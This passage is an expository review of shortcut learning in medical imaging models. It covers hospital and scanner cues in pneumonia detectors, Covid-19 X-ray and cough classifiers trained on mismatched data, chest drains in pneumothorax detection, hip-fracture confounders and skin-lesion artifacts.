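These results show that a network can identify the hospital from an image, but not that a network trained to detect pneumonia uses that information. Compton and colleagues came closer to testing this by examining networks that they had trained only to detect disease. They gave the internal values from which each network calculates its answer to a simple classifier, which could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals that had supplied no training data. The same values predicted disease with only 70 to 80% accuracy. However, information can be present in a network without affecting its output. Compton and colleagues cite earlier work in which the internal values of an untrained network with random settings already tended to group images by scanner.

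Mount Sinai's own announcement, *Artificial Intelligence May Fall Short When Analyzing Data Across Multiple Health Systems*, was less cautious than the paper. It states that the networks "cheated at their predictive task" by using the prevalence of pneumonia, while the paper says only that the pooled network's score was likely due to its adjusting to the prevalence at each hospital. The team also ran an experiment that could give better evidence, by changing the link between hospital and disease without changing the images.

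### Changing the prevalence on purpose

Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. They kept the prevalence of pneumonia at 5% in every group and equal between men and women, but varied how many of the cases came from each hospital. They trained a network on each group and tested it on held-out patients from the two hospitals and on the Indiana images. The earlier version of the paper includes all the results.

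| Group | Prevalence at NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| NIH mild | 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai mild | 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal score was lowest when pneumonia was equally common among the patients from each hospital, and it rose as the gap in prevalence widened. The team had selected the internal test patients in the same way as the training patients, so the hospital was just as useful a cue in the test. If the test proportions exactly matched those in training, ranking patients by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.5 in the balanced group, about 0.71 in the mild groups and about 0.76 in the severe ones.

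The strongest evidence in the study that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia comes from the two groups in which most of the pneumonia was at NIH. The networks for these groups scored 0.807 and 0.849, well above the score for the balanced group, as they would if they had learned to associate the look of an NIH image with pneumonia. In the original data, a network might have ranked Mount Sinai patients higher because they really were sicker. But in these two groups, the older and sicker patients at Mount Sinai were mostly negative, which should have made a detector of general illness do worse.

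The results from Indiana are weaker evidence. All four unbalanced networks scored lower there than the balanced one, and the severe groups scored lower than the mild ones. But these scores depend on the same 39 positive images, and their confidence intervals overlap (0.552 to 0.730 for the most extreme Mount Sinai group and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced group). Zech and colleagues report tests comparing each network's internal score with its own score in Indiana, but none of whether the unbalanced networks did worse in Indiana than the balanced one.

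The experiment also cannot show why using the hospital as a cue would lower the AUC in Indiana. If every Indiana image had the same site signal, the signal would shift every patient's score in the same direction and leave the ranking unchanged. The unbalanced networks may have learned less about lungs because the hospital was an easier cue, or some Indiana images may have looked more like Mount Sinai's than others did. In the severe groups, 99% of the pneumonia cases also came from one hospital, so those networks trained on less varied examples of the disease.

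The team acknowledged that they had no analysis plan before they began, and they planned the work on recognising hospitals only after training the pneumonia detectors. This is a reason to be careful with the small differences in Indiana, but it matters less for the internal results, which are large and follow the prevalence in both directions.

### When a second hospital's data help or hurt

The network trained on both hospitals in their natural proportions had the highest AUC in Indiana, at 0.815, against 0.756 for the Mount Sinai network and 0.725 for the NIH network. The intervals overlap, so this does not establish that pooling helped, but nothing here suggests that it did harm. The pooled network's published fall from 0.931 internally to 0.815 in Indiana reflects an internal score that was too high to be a fair forecast, rather than unusually poor performance in Indiana. The same network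 scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH.

The amount of data may explain why the natural pool did better in Indiana than the engineered groups. It supplied roughly 11,000 positive images for training, while each engineered group had only about 700 positive patients. The extra examples could have helped a network learn more about pneumonia even as it learned to recognise the hospital. The network trained on the natural pool was still far from useful for screening. At the cut-off that caught 38 of the 39 cases in Indiana, it would have raised about 2,900 false alarms.

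Compton and colleagues investigated whether pooling can do harm. They trained networks on one of their four collections, with and without a second, and tested both versions on held-out images from both collections. They did this for nine labels and every ordered pair of collections, 108 settings in all. For each network they recorded the lowest accuracy among four groups, the sick and the healthy patients at each hospital. Adding the second hospital reduced this worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings, or 43%, although the added images came from one of the test hospitals and so should have been as helpful as new data could be. When the researchers kept the total number of training images constant, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of settings.

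They attribute the losses to a shortcut. Suppose pneumonia is common at hospital A and rare at hospital B. A network that guesses the diagnosis from the hospital will do well on A's sick patients and B's healthy ones, and badly on A's healthy patients and B's sick ones. In 37 of the 47 settings with a loss, accuracy rose for the patients such a guess would get right and fell for the others. A network that had only learned more about the disease should not have become less accurate for either group.

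The harm was usually greater when the disease was rarer in the added collection than in the original one. Extra data almost always helped networks detect an enlarged heart but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia, even though the prevalence of both varied greatly between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest, as one of several possible reasons, that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so a network relies less on the hospital as a cue. Evening out the prevalence reduced the harm in some cases but not all.

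Unlike AUC, worst-group accuracy depends on the cut-off between positive and negative. If the added data make a disease rarer overall, a network will tend to give everyone a lower probability, and more sick patients will fall below the cut-off whether or not the network recognises the hospital. This could explain part of the link with prevalence. The typical worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 0.16, so in many settings the networks were already misclassifying most patients in at least one group. But a general drop in probabilities would not easily explain the pattern in the 37 settings, because it would make the networks more accurate for healthy patients and less accurate for sick ones, and each side of that comparison contains both.

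Compton and colleagues contrast their findings with the belief that training on several sources always gives a more general model, and they cite Zech and colleagues for it. Zech and colleagues did not claim this. Their pooled network did better on average, but they argued that its best score was misleading. They also tested at Indiana, which had supplied no training data, while Compton and colleagues tested only at hospitals that had supplied some. Pooling could leave some patients at the original hospitals worse off and still help at a third hospital, and neither study provided enough evidence to show how often that happens.

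### What a lower score at a new hospital means

More recent external tests have given very different results. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of CNN on each of the four public collections and tested them on the other three. Internal AUCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.94, but many external AUCs were close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The networks trained on NIH images scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on Stanford's. They also trained a network to identify which collection an image came from, which it did almost perfectly, and they link the poor external results to the kind of signal that identifies a collection.

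In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) made the same move from NIH to Stanford, but performance fell far less. Their DenseNet-121's average AUC over eight findings fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. Over ten findings, it rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 at two hospitals in Hanoi. They think the labels may be the reason. A program extracted the NIH labels from reports, while panels of radiologists agreed on the Stanford and Hanoi labels, and a network can appear to improve when the test labels contain fewer mistakes.

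The two studies used different findings and different labels for the Stanford images, but that seems unlikely to explain the difference between a score of 0.82 and one of about chance. The lower figures may be partly due to how the networks were trained or how the data were prepared. Rafferty and Rajan ran each network with a single random seed, and their results varied widely with the network's design. One network trained on Stanford's images scored 0.88 on the Spanish collection, and a closely related one scored 0.54. If hospital signals alone were responsible, similar networks would probably fail in more similar ways.

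Other systems have continued to perform well in new settings. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, a 2026 paper on a system developed in Thailand, reports an average AUC of 0.994 on images like those in its training data and 0.970 on 5,992 cases from 13 Thai hospitals. It attributes more of the change to missed cases than to ranking.

*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a competition in which every entry scored higher on external images from NIH than on internal ones from Spain. The organisers warn against concluding that new hospitals are easier. The two sets of images differed in the mix of diseases and in how common each one was, and the scoring measure is sensitive to both.

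A model can also have a good AUC at a new hospital and still fail in a way that would matter in practice. The network that Chapagai and colleagues trained could still distinguish patients with fluid in the lungs from those without it at Stanford, with an AUC above 0.82. But with the cut-off chosen at NIH, the share of patients with fluid that it flagged fell from 42% to less than 1%. A shortcut need not be the cause, since a shift in all the patients' scores would be enough.

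Zech and colleagues had written in 2018 that a network could do better or worse at a new hospital for many reasons, including how severe the cases were and how carefully somebody had labelled them. A network trained on noisy labels might do better elsewhere if a doctor there had picked out clear examples of sick and healthy lungs. A fall in score at a new hospital is therefore a reason to look for a tank problem, but showing that a particular cue is responsible requires something like their experiment with prevalence.

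## Covid-19 detectors trained on mismatched collections

In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues pooled, pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH, so the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. Source and diagnosis were even more closely linked in the data used to train many of the first Covid-19 detectors. Developers took X-rays of patients with Covid-19 from one set of sources and X-rays of patients without it from another, so a network could get nearly every answer right by recognising where an image came from.

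### Where the images came from

The main source of positive images in early 2020 was a public repository that Cohen and colleagues compiled from figures in scientific papers and from websites. It held only 144 frontal X-rays in April 2020. For images without Covid-19, researchers used older and much larger collections, such as the one from NIH.

*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes a team that combined 50 Covid-19 images from the Cohen repository with 50 healthy ones from a collection on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and reported 98% accuracy. All the Kaggle images were of children. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) found that 16 of the 61 studies it reviewed had used this collection for comparison,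 often without mentioning that the patients were between one and five years old. A network trained on these children and on adults with Covid-19 could score well by distinguishing small chests from large ones.

*Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) describes another such combination, of 655 X-rays from Covid-19 patients and 1,069 from patients whose pneumonia predated the disease. X-rays taken before the virus existed are useful as negative examples because none of the patients could have had Covid-19. But if all the negative images are old and all the positive ones are new, a model can predict the diagnosis from any change in equipment or image processing over the years.

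Some developers also lost track of where their images came from. Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for collections assembled from other collections and released under a new name. The makers of one such collection did not realise that one of its component datasets already contained another. A developer could therefore train on one collection and test on another without knowing that they shared images.

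Teams that collected their own images tended to report more modest results. Maguolo and Nanni cite an Italian group that trained on 250 positive and 250 negative X-rays from its own dataset and reached an AUC of 0.80. A Spanish group reported accuracies of 97% for severe cases, 88% for moderate and 66% for mild, and its network could not detect patients without symptoms. If mild cases are this hard to see on an X-ray, an accuracy of 98% could mean that the positive images were mostly of severe cases, that the network was using something other than the disease, or both. Roberts and colleagues think severe and unusual cases are likely to be overrepresented in images from publications.

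### Hiding the lungs

Maguolo and Nanni tested how much a network could learn from these collections with the signs of disease hidden. They shrank each X-ray until its shorter side was 360 pixels and covered the centre with a black square of 300 by 300 pixels, blocking out most of the lungs. They then trained AlexNet, an early CNN, to identify which of four collections an image came from: the Cohen repository, the NIH set, Stanford's CheXpert or the children's X-rays from Kaggle.

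With the lungs hidden, the network distinguished the Covid-19 images from the NIH images with an AUC of 0.928, from the CheXpert images with 0.987, and from the children's X-rays with 0.993. The 98% accuracy reported for Covid-19 images and children's X-rays is therefore weak evidence that the network had detected Covid-19. Maguolo and Nanni also tried to remove two obvious clues by evening out the contrast and cropping the images to similar proportions. In this version, which used a smaller black square, the three AUCs fell only slightly, to 0.921, 0.957 and 0.974.

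In another experiment, the researchers trained the network to separate Covid-19 images from all others but left out one of the three negative collections. They then tested it on new Covid-19 images and the omitted collection. The AUC fell to 0.68 when that collection was NIH and to 0.62 when it was CheXpert. With the children's X-rays it was between 0.36 and 0.42, worse than guessing, so the network usually gave the children higher Covid-19 scores than the Covid-19 patients.

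Maguolo and Nanni have a plausible explanation for this. Doctors from all over the world contributed to the Cohen repository, so its images had little in common, while each of the other collections had a recognisable look. The network may have learned what the negative collections looked like and labelled everything else as Covid-19. The children's X-rays looked even less like the adult negatives than the Covid-19 images did.

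These experiments show that the image borders contained enough information to produce very high scores, but not that the published detectors, whose inputs included the lungs, relied on the borders. Testing that requires examining how a detector trained on complete images makes its predictions.

### Markers, edges and shoulders

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of detector that others had published and examined what it used. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They trained a DenseNet-121, the design that Zech and colleagues had used, on two datasets:

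| | Images with Covid-19 | Images without Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 from the Cohen repository | 112,120 from NIH |
| Dataset II | 1,596 from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia |

These are the sizes of the full collections, before the team excluded unsuitable images such as side views. Dataset I imitates the mismatched data of the early studies. Dataset II was meant to be a fairer case, because its images came from one region and a single research team had published both halves. Maguolo and Nanni had suggested that a negative collection resembling the Covid-19 images might solve the problem.

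Networks trained on Dataset I did very well on held-out images from that dataset, but DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks lost half of their performance on Dataset II. This probably means that they lost half of their margin above an AUC of 0.5, so an AUC of 0.98, for example, would fall to 0.74. Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on held-out images from that dataset but poorly on Dataset I, so using images from one region did not solve the problem. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and an earlier period, while the positives came from several hospitals.

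The team checked other explanations for the loss. Simpler networks had the same problem, so the size of the DenseNet was not to blame. The team also considered whether the task was harder in Spain, where the label depended on a laboratory test and some infected patients may have had normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19. The networks might still have learned real signs of disease and failed to recognise them in images processed differently, so the team looked at individual images to find out what the networks were using.

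They made saliency maps by gradually changing a reference X-ray without Covid-19 into the X-ray under study and measuring how much each pixel affected the output along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also highlighted the left and right side markers, whose style differed between the collections. Other highlighted areas included the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and arrows that appeared only in the Cohen repository. Radiologists do not routinely use these areas to look for Covid-19.

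A saliency map shows which parts of an image affect a network's output, but not how they would have to change to alter its answer. DeGrave and colleagues therefore trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) to convert X-rays without Covid-19 into images resembling those with it, and the reverse. In a GAN, one network produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The team also required that converting an image back restore the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

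The GANs made the lungs cloudier to add Covid-19 and clearer to remove it, as a radiologist would expect. They also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. When the team ran the detectors on the converted images, the predictions reliably changed. That result alone doesn't show which change mattered, because the GANs had altered the lungs and the irrelevant features together.

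Editing the images by hand gave more specific evidence. In one test, the team swapped the side markers between an X-ray with Covid-19 and one without. The swap lowered the network's log odds of disease by 5.63 for the Covid-19 patient and raised them by 13.85 for the other patient. Adding 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the increase of 13.85 multiplied them by about a million. As a control, the team swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. Their p-values imply that none of these swaps lowered the first patient's log odds as much, and only four raised the second patient's more.

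Patient position also affected the predictions. Shoulders tended to appear at the very top of the Covid-19 images and slightly lower in the others. Moving the shoulders to the top corners in an image of a patient without Covid-19 raised the log odds of a Covid-19 prediction by 6.57, multiplying the odds by about 700. Because these edits left the lungs unchanged, they are strong evidence that the detectors used markers and position. The figures come from a few example images, so they do not measure how often such cues decided a diagnosis.

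### Shortcuts that pass an external test

Some cues, like the portable X-rays at Mount Sinai, exist at many hospitals, so a shortcut can also work on outside data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks tested on images from new hospitals could recognise a patient's sex and the projection, meaning whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. The difference in shoulder position also existed in both datasets. A detector that used these cues would keep some of its accuracy in an external test without recognising Covid-19.

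Projection is a good example because staff usually X-ray very sick patients from the front, as Roberts and colleagues point out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the Covid-19 patients and 20% of the other patients have front-to-back X-rays at both the training hospital and the test hospital. If a network used only projection to compare each Covid-19 patient with each other patient, it would rank 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the pairs correctly. Another 38% would be ties, which count half, so its AUC would be 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75 at both hospitals. Because the AUC would not fall in the external test, somebody might conclude that the network had learned to recognise the disease.

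DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of Covid-19, because half of it disappeared on outside data and shortcuts probably account for some of the rest. This reasoning assumes that shortcuts caused the whole loss, but differences in image processing could also have made real signs harder to recognise. The edited images are better evidence for the general conclusion than for any particular percentage.

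In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images. Identifying the hospital would then be much less useful for predicting the diagnosis, although the prevalence of Covid-19 could still differ between hospitals. They also say that changing the design of a network had little effect compared with collecting better data.

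### Coughs, voices and who took part

Researchers also tried to detect Covid-19 from recordings of coughs and speech, which people could make at home on a phone. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues had found 93 papers by July 2022 reporting evidence that this could work (*Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, 2022). In 44 of them, the AUC or F1 score was above 0.90.

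Coppock and colleagues collected a much larger set of recordings as part of the British government's response to the pandemic. They recruited 67,842 adults between March 2021 and March 2022, of whom 23,514 had tested positive by PCR, the standard laboratory test for the virus. The participants recorded themselves coughing, breathing out sharply and reading the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea".

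Everyone followed the same recording instructions, so the positive and negative recordings did not come from separate collections. But the way participants were recruited linked infection to symptoms. Some joined through NHS Test and Trace, where most people had taken a test because they had symptoms. Others joined through REACT, a survey that tested a random sample of the population whether or not they felt ill, and which contributed a higher proportion of negative participants. As a result, infected people in the study were especially likely to have symptoms, and uninfected people to have none. A network could therefore predict the test result by detecting cold symptoms in the recordings.

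Coppock and colleagues give the correlation between symptoms and infection as 0.66 among their participants and 0.15 in a general population where 2% of people are infected. The comparison exaggerates the effect of recruitment on symptoms, because this kind of correlation also rises with the share of people infected. In one of the populations the team simulated, 65% of infected people and 20% of others had symptoms. At those rates, the correlation would be about 0.15 with 2% infected and about 0.45 with 35% infected, the share in the study. Only the rise from 0.45 to 0.66 would reflect a closer link between symptoms and infection.

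The team's best network had an AUC of 0.846 when they divided the participants at random into training and test groups, as earlier studies had done. They then built a test set in which symptoms did not predict infection. They grouped people by recruitment route, age band, gender and answers to six questions about their health, such as whether they had a cough or a sore throat, and included equal numbers of infected and uninfected people in each group. On the 907 infected and 907 uninfected people in this matched set, the AUC was 0.619. Training a new network on matched participants raised it only to 0.635.

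The fall from 0.846 to 0.619 does not mean that everything in between was an accident of recruitment. Covid-19 really does cause coughs, and a network that hears one has learned something useful about the disease. Matching removes that real link along with the exaggerated one. A better estimate of how the network would do in practice comes from a test set that the team built to resemble the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected people and 20% of others:

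| What the prediction used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Recordings only | 0.733 |
| Symptoms and personal details such as age | 0.757 |
| Both | 0.787 |

Recordings did slightly worse than a questionnaire, and adding them to the questionnaire improved the AUC by 0.03. Whether they are worth adding depends on how common the infection is and how harmful it is to isolate healthy people. For some combinations of the two, the questionnaire alone was the better choice. Coppock and colleagues found a larger gap in another group's data, where symptoms had an AUC of 0.81 and recordings 0.68.

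The remaining score of about 0.62 on matched participants could come from a sound that only Covid-19 causes, or from unmeasured differences such as background noise or unreported symptoms. To investigate, the team replaced the measurements from each infected person's recording with those of the most similar recording from an uninfected person. A simpler model had scored 0.60 on the original matched recordings and still scored 0.55 after the replacement. Since every recording now came from an uninfected person, no sound specific to Covid-19 could explain that score. The team takes this as a sign of unmeasured confounders but says its results are not conclusive.

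### Fitness for clinical use

Roberts and colleagues searched for papers from January to early October 2020 that described new machine learning models for diagnosing Covid-19 from chest X-rays or CT scans, or for predicting how patients would fare. They screened the full text of 415 papers and kept 319, then excluded 258 of these, mostly because the methods were not documented well enough to reproduce. They judged none of the remaining 61 models to be of potential clinical use. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, report the same verdict but give the number as 62.

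The most common serious weakness was the choice of patients, which Roberts and colleagues rated as having a high risk of bias in 45 of the 61 studies. Their reasons included the comparison of adults with children and the use of public images whose diagnosis nobody could confirm. In 47 studies, the developers tested their models only internally. Thirteen studies reported an external test, but one of those tests used data that were also in the training set.

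Not all 61 models necessarily had a tank problem. Roberts and colleagues assessed the papers without running the models, and they also marked studies down for small samples and poor statistical reporting. Their verdict means that the papers gave no adequate reason to trust the models, though a few models may have been better than their documentation suggested. The review excluded some well-regarded papers from the final 61 because they described their algorithms too briefly.

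Later work has nevertheless treated shortcuts as a central reason for the failure. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* calls them a major reason for the lack of clinically viable models, and presents software that checks large collections of X-rays for problems before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether a cue, such as sharpness or contrast, separates the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones. Both cues did so in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This result is encouraging for the newer datasets, but it rules out only the cues the networks were built to find.

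A later review, *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, still reports AUCs of up to 0.95 for Covid-19 imaging and praises models for producing maps that highlight diseased areas of the lung. Neither a high AUC nor such a map rules out a shortcut. The networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained also had high internal scores, and some of their saliency maps highlighted the lungs, yet swapping a marker could change the predicted odds of Covid-19 by a factor of hundreds or more.

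## Signs of treatment and suspicion read as disease

Many medical images contain signs of a clinician's suspicion or treatment. A chest drain on an X-ray often means a doctor has already found a collapsed lung, and ink beside a mole often means a dermatologist was worried about it. A model can predict the diagnosis from the drain or the ink without recognising the disease. In patient records, the tests a doctor ordered can be the same kind of cue.

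Side markers and scanner settings vary from hospital to hospital, but doctors everywhere drain collapsed lungs and measure suspicious moles. A model that relies on signs of this care can therefore pass an external test, as can one that relies on whether an X-ray was portable. These signs stop correlating with disease when somebody uses the model on patients whom no doctor has assessed yet.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

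In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors commonly treat it with a drain, a tube that lets the air out. In the NIH collection, the label "pneumothorax" covers patients with and without a drain. A network trained on that label could learn to detect either the edge of the collapsed lung, which can be a faint line, or the drain, which is easy to see.

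*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a DenseNet-121 that John Zech had trained on the NIH images to reproduce CheXNet. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team then recorded which test images showed a drain and scored the network separately on those with and without one. The positive predictive value in the table is the share of the network's positive predictions that were correct.

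| Patients with a collapsed lung | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, where the data contain unlabelled groups and the model performs poorly on one of them, but the overall score does not show it.

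The untreated patients are the ones who need a detector. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, and a doctor who has just inserted a drain already knows about the collapse. If a hospital used the network to move urgent X-rays to the front of the queue, its AUC of 0.77 for untreated patients means it would rank an untreated patient below a patient without a collapsed lung in 23% of pairs, compared with 6% for a treated patient.

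The published figures do not quite fit together. If the team compared both groups with the same patients without a collapsed lung, the overall AUC should be the average of 0.94 and 0.77, weighted by the size of each group. With drains in 80% of cases, that would be 0.91. The reported 0.87 would fit a share of about 60%. According to the drain labels in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), the share in an NIH test set is 63%. The difference in positive predictive value may also be misleading, because this measure rises with the number of cases in a group. If there were four times as many treated cases as untreated ones, the values would be about 0.86 and 0.60 even if the network detected both equally well and the same false alarms counted against each group.

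The gap in AUC does not have this problem, but it has another possible explanation. Doctors are more likely to drain a large collapse, which is also easier to see, so a network that ignored drains might still do better on treated patients. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* used 3,062 X-rays of patients lying down, 760 of them with a collapsed lung, and recorded both the size of the collapse and the presence of tubes. Detectors trained only on public data had AUCs of at most 0.778 and a strong bias towards tubes. In some groups of patients, the tubes left the detectors unable to detect a collapsed lung.

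The same study trained another detector on fewer images, some of which had the edge of the collapsed lung marked. Its AUC was 0.877, and tubes influenced it much less. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded every image with a drain, marked the collapsed area with boxes, and reported AUCs above 0.94 for both of its systems. These scores come from different patients, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.77 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found. But they suggest that software can detect a collapsed lung well without relying on a drain, at least if the training data show where the collapse is.

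### Newer chest X-ray models

Many newer models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, using a method called CLIP. One network processes the image and another the text, and training brings their outputs closer together when the image and text match. Without further training, the model can then classify an X-ray by whether its output is closer to the one for "Chest Pneumothorax" or the one for "Chest No Findings".

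Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six such models on collapsed lungs with and without drains. Their score combined the share of cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five of the models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher when the patients with collapsed lungs had drains. The abstract attributes this gap to all six models, but the results exclude CXR-CLIP. It had an AUC of only 0.45 for collapsed lungs on the MIMIC collection, so it may not have learned enough about the condition for a drain to make a difference.

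Pedersen and colleagues used a different method to study MedCLIP, one of the other five. They left the model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its internal values to detect collapsed lungs in NIH images. The AUC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without, a much smaller gap than between 0.94 and 0.77.

This small gap is weak evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains. The researchers' counts suggest that they tested the model separately on patients with drains and patients without. A drain cannot help rank two patients who both have one, so a model that used only drains would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap. A better test would compare patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain with patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung.

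The drain labels were also unreliable. For the images without a collapsed lung, Pedersen and colleagues reused labels that Sourget and colleagues had produced with a network. They looked at five images and found that three labelled as having no drain had one. The labels also put drains in 46% of the test images without a collapsed lung, which seems high even though doctors use drains for other conditions too.

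Pedersen and colleagues nevertheless see signs of a shortcut in how MedCLIP's confidence develops. Earlier work had found that cues confined to one spot affect the later stages of a network, and MedCLIP became confident about collapsed lungs only in its later stages. But this happened whether or not patients had drains, so the model may have been recognising the disease itself.

*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) provides clearer evidence, but much less of it. It describes a model that explains its answers in words. In one case, the model wrongly reported a collapsed lung and, when asked, gave the chest drain as its evidence. The developers think this openness is an advantage because a doctor can dismiss the mistake, but that requires somebody to read the explanation. A single case also cannot show how often the model makes this mistake or whether its explanations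 always match what determined its answer.

Some commercial products report tubes as findings. In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023) tested one of these, Annalise CXR, on 2,568 chest X-ray studies from Australia and the United States. It detected breathing tubes, feeding tubes and central lines with AUCs above 0.99. Several of the researchers worked for the company that makes it. The paper cites chest drains as the classic example of hidden stratification, but the researchers did not test whether the product detected collapsed lungs equally well with and without drains. A system that recognises tubes this well could use them as a cue for disease, but its developers could also use its tube findings to check whether it does.

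### What a hip X-ray reveals about a patient's care

An X-ray can also contain traces of care that are harder to see than a drain. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, tested how many of these a network could detect. They used 23,557 hip X-rays, about 3% of which showed a fracture, from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai. For each image they also had five facts about the patient (sex, age, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about the hospital's process, such as the department, the scanner and whether the doctor had ordered the image as a priority.

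The team used a CNN already trained on ImageNet to convert each X-ray into a set of numbers, then trained a separate simple model to predict each fact from those numbers. All 20 models, including the one for fracture, did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's model and 0.98 for its manufacturer. How urgently the doctor wanted the X-ray was about as predictable (0.79) as a hip fracture (0.78).

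Fifteen of these 19 facts were associated with fracture in the whole dataset, and the other four were associated with it on at least one scanner. A model that used only the hospital-process facts had an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

Badgeley and colleagues tested whether the fracture detector relied on such facts by comparing the same 207 test images with fractures against different sets of images without fractures. In the strictest test, they chose images without fractures from patients who were similar to the fracture patients in everything on record.

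| Images without fractures | AUC | Share wrongly flagged as fractures |
|---|---|---|
| All those in the test set | 0.78 | 26% |
| A random selection | 0.77 | 23% |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 34% |
| Matched on all patient facts | 0.67 | 45% |
| Matched on patient and hospital-process facts | 0.52 | 63% |

With full matching, the detector did no better than guessing (the 95% confidence interval for its AUC was 0.46 to 0.58). At the same cut-off, it flagged 153 of the 207 fractures in both the full and the fully matched test sets, but its false-positive rate was more than twice as high in the matched set. It had been giving high scores to patients whose circumstances resembled those of fracture patients. Matching on age and sex alone barely changed the AUC, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

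The AUC of 0.52 on the matched test measures what the detector can learn from the bone itself, which appears to be almost nothing. For ordinary patients at Mount Sinai, 0.78 is the better estimate of the detector's performance, because falls cause hip fractures and matching removes that real link along with the accidental ones, as it did with symptoms in the Covid-19 recordings.

The detector's design may be partly responsible. The team shrank every X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and reduced it to ten numbers, which could have removed the thin line of a fracture but kept the general look of a scanner's images. They also tested a detector that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide, which first located the hip joint and then examined that area at a much higher resolution. Its AUC was 0.99 on both randomly selected and fully matched patients. But the patients in its data all came from emergency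 departments, and the team had fewer facts to match them on, so the better result could be due to the design, the data or both.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that even the Adelaide detector, which detected 98% of all fractures, detected only 90% of the subtle ones. Hidden stratification can therefore occur because some cases are harder to see, even when no signs of medical care are involved.

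### Pen marks and rulers in skin photographs

Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a lesion they plan to biopsy, and they may measure a worrying one with a ruler. The ink and rulers appear in the photographs that developers use to train classifiers. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) identified ink, ruler scales, hair and dark corners in ISIC 2019, a large public collection of magnified skin images, so that developers could reduce their influence. According to *CAMEO* (2026), Bissoto and colleagues found that classifiers trained on such collections remained accurate even with the lesion removed from the image, and suspected that the classifiers were using rulers, ink, hair and the borders of the frame.

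*CAMEO* reports that a ruler in the upper-right corner of some images dominated the saliency maps of a skin classifier. This is weaker evidence than removing the lesion, because the mapping method responds strongly to any sharp, high-contrast edge and might highlight a ruler that hardly affected the diagnosis. The developers set the upper-right part of the map to zero, which kept the ruler out of later steps that used the map but would not stop the classifier from using the ruler.

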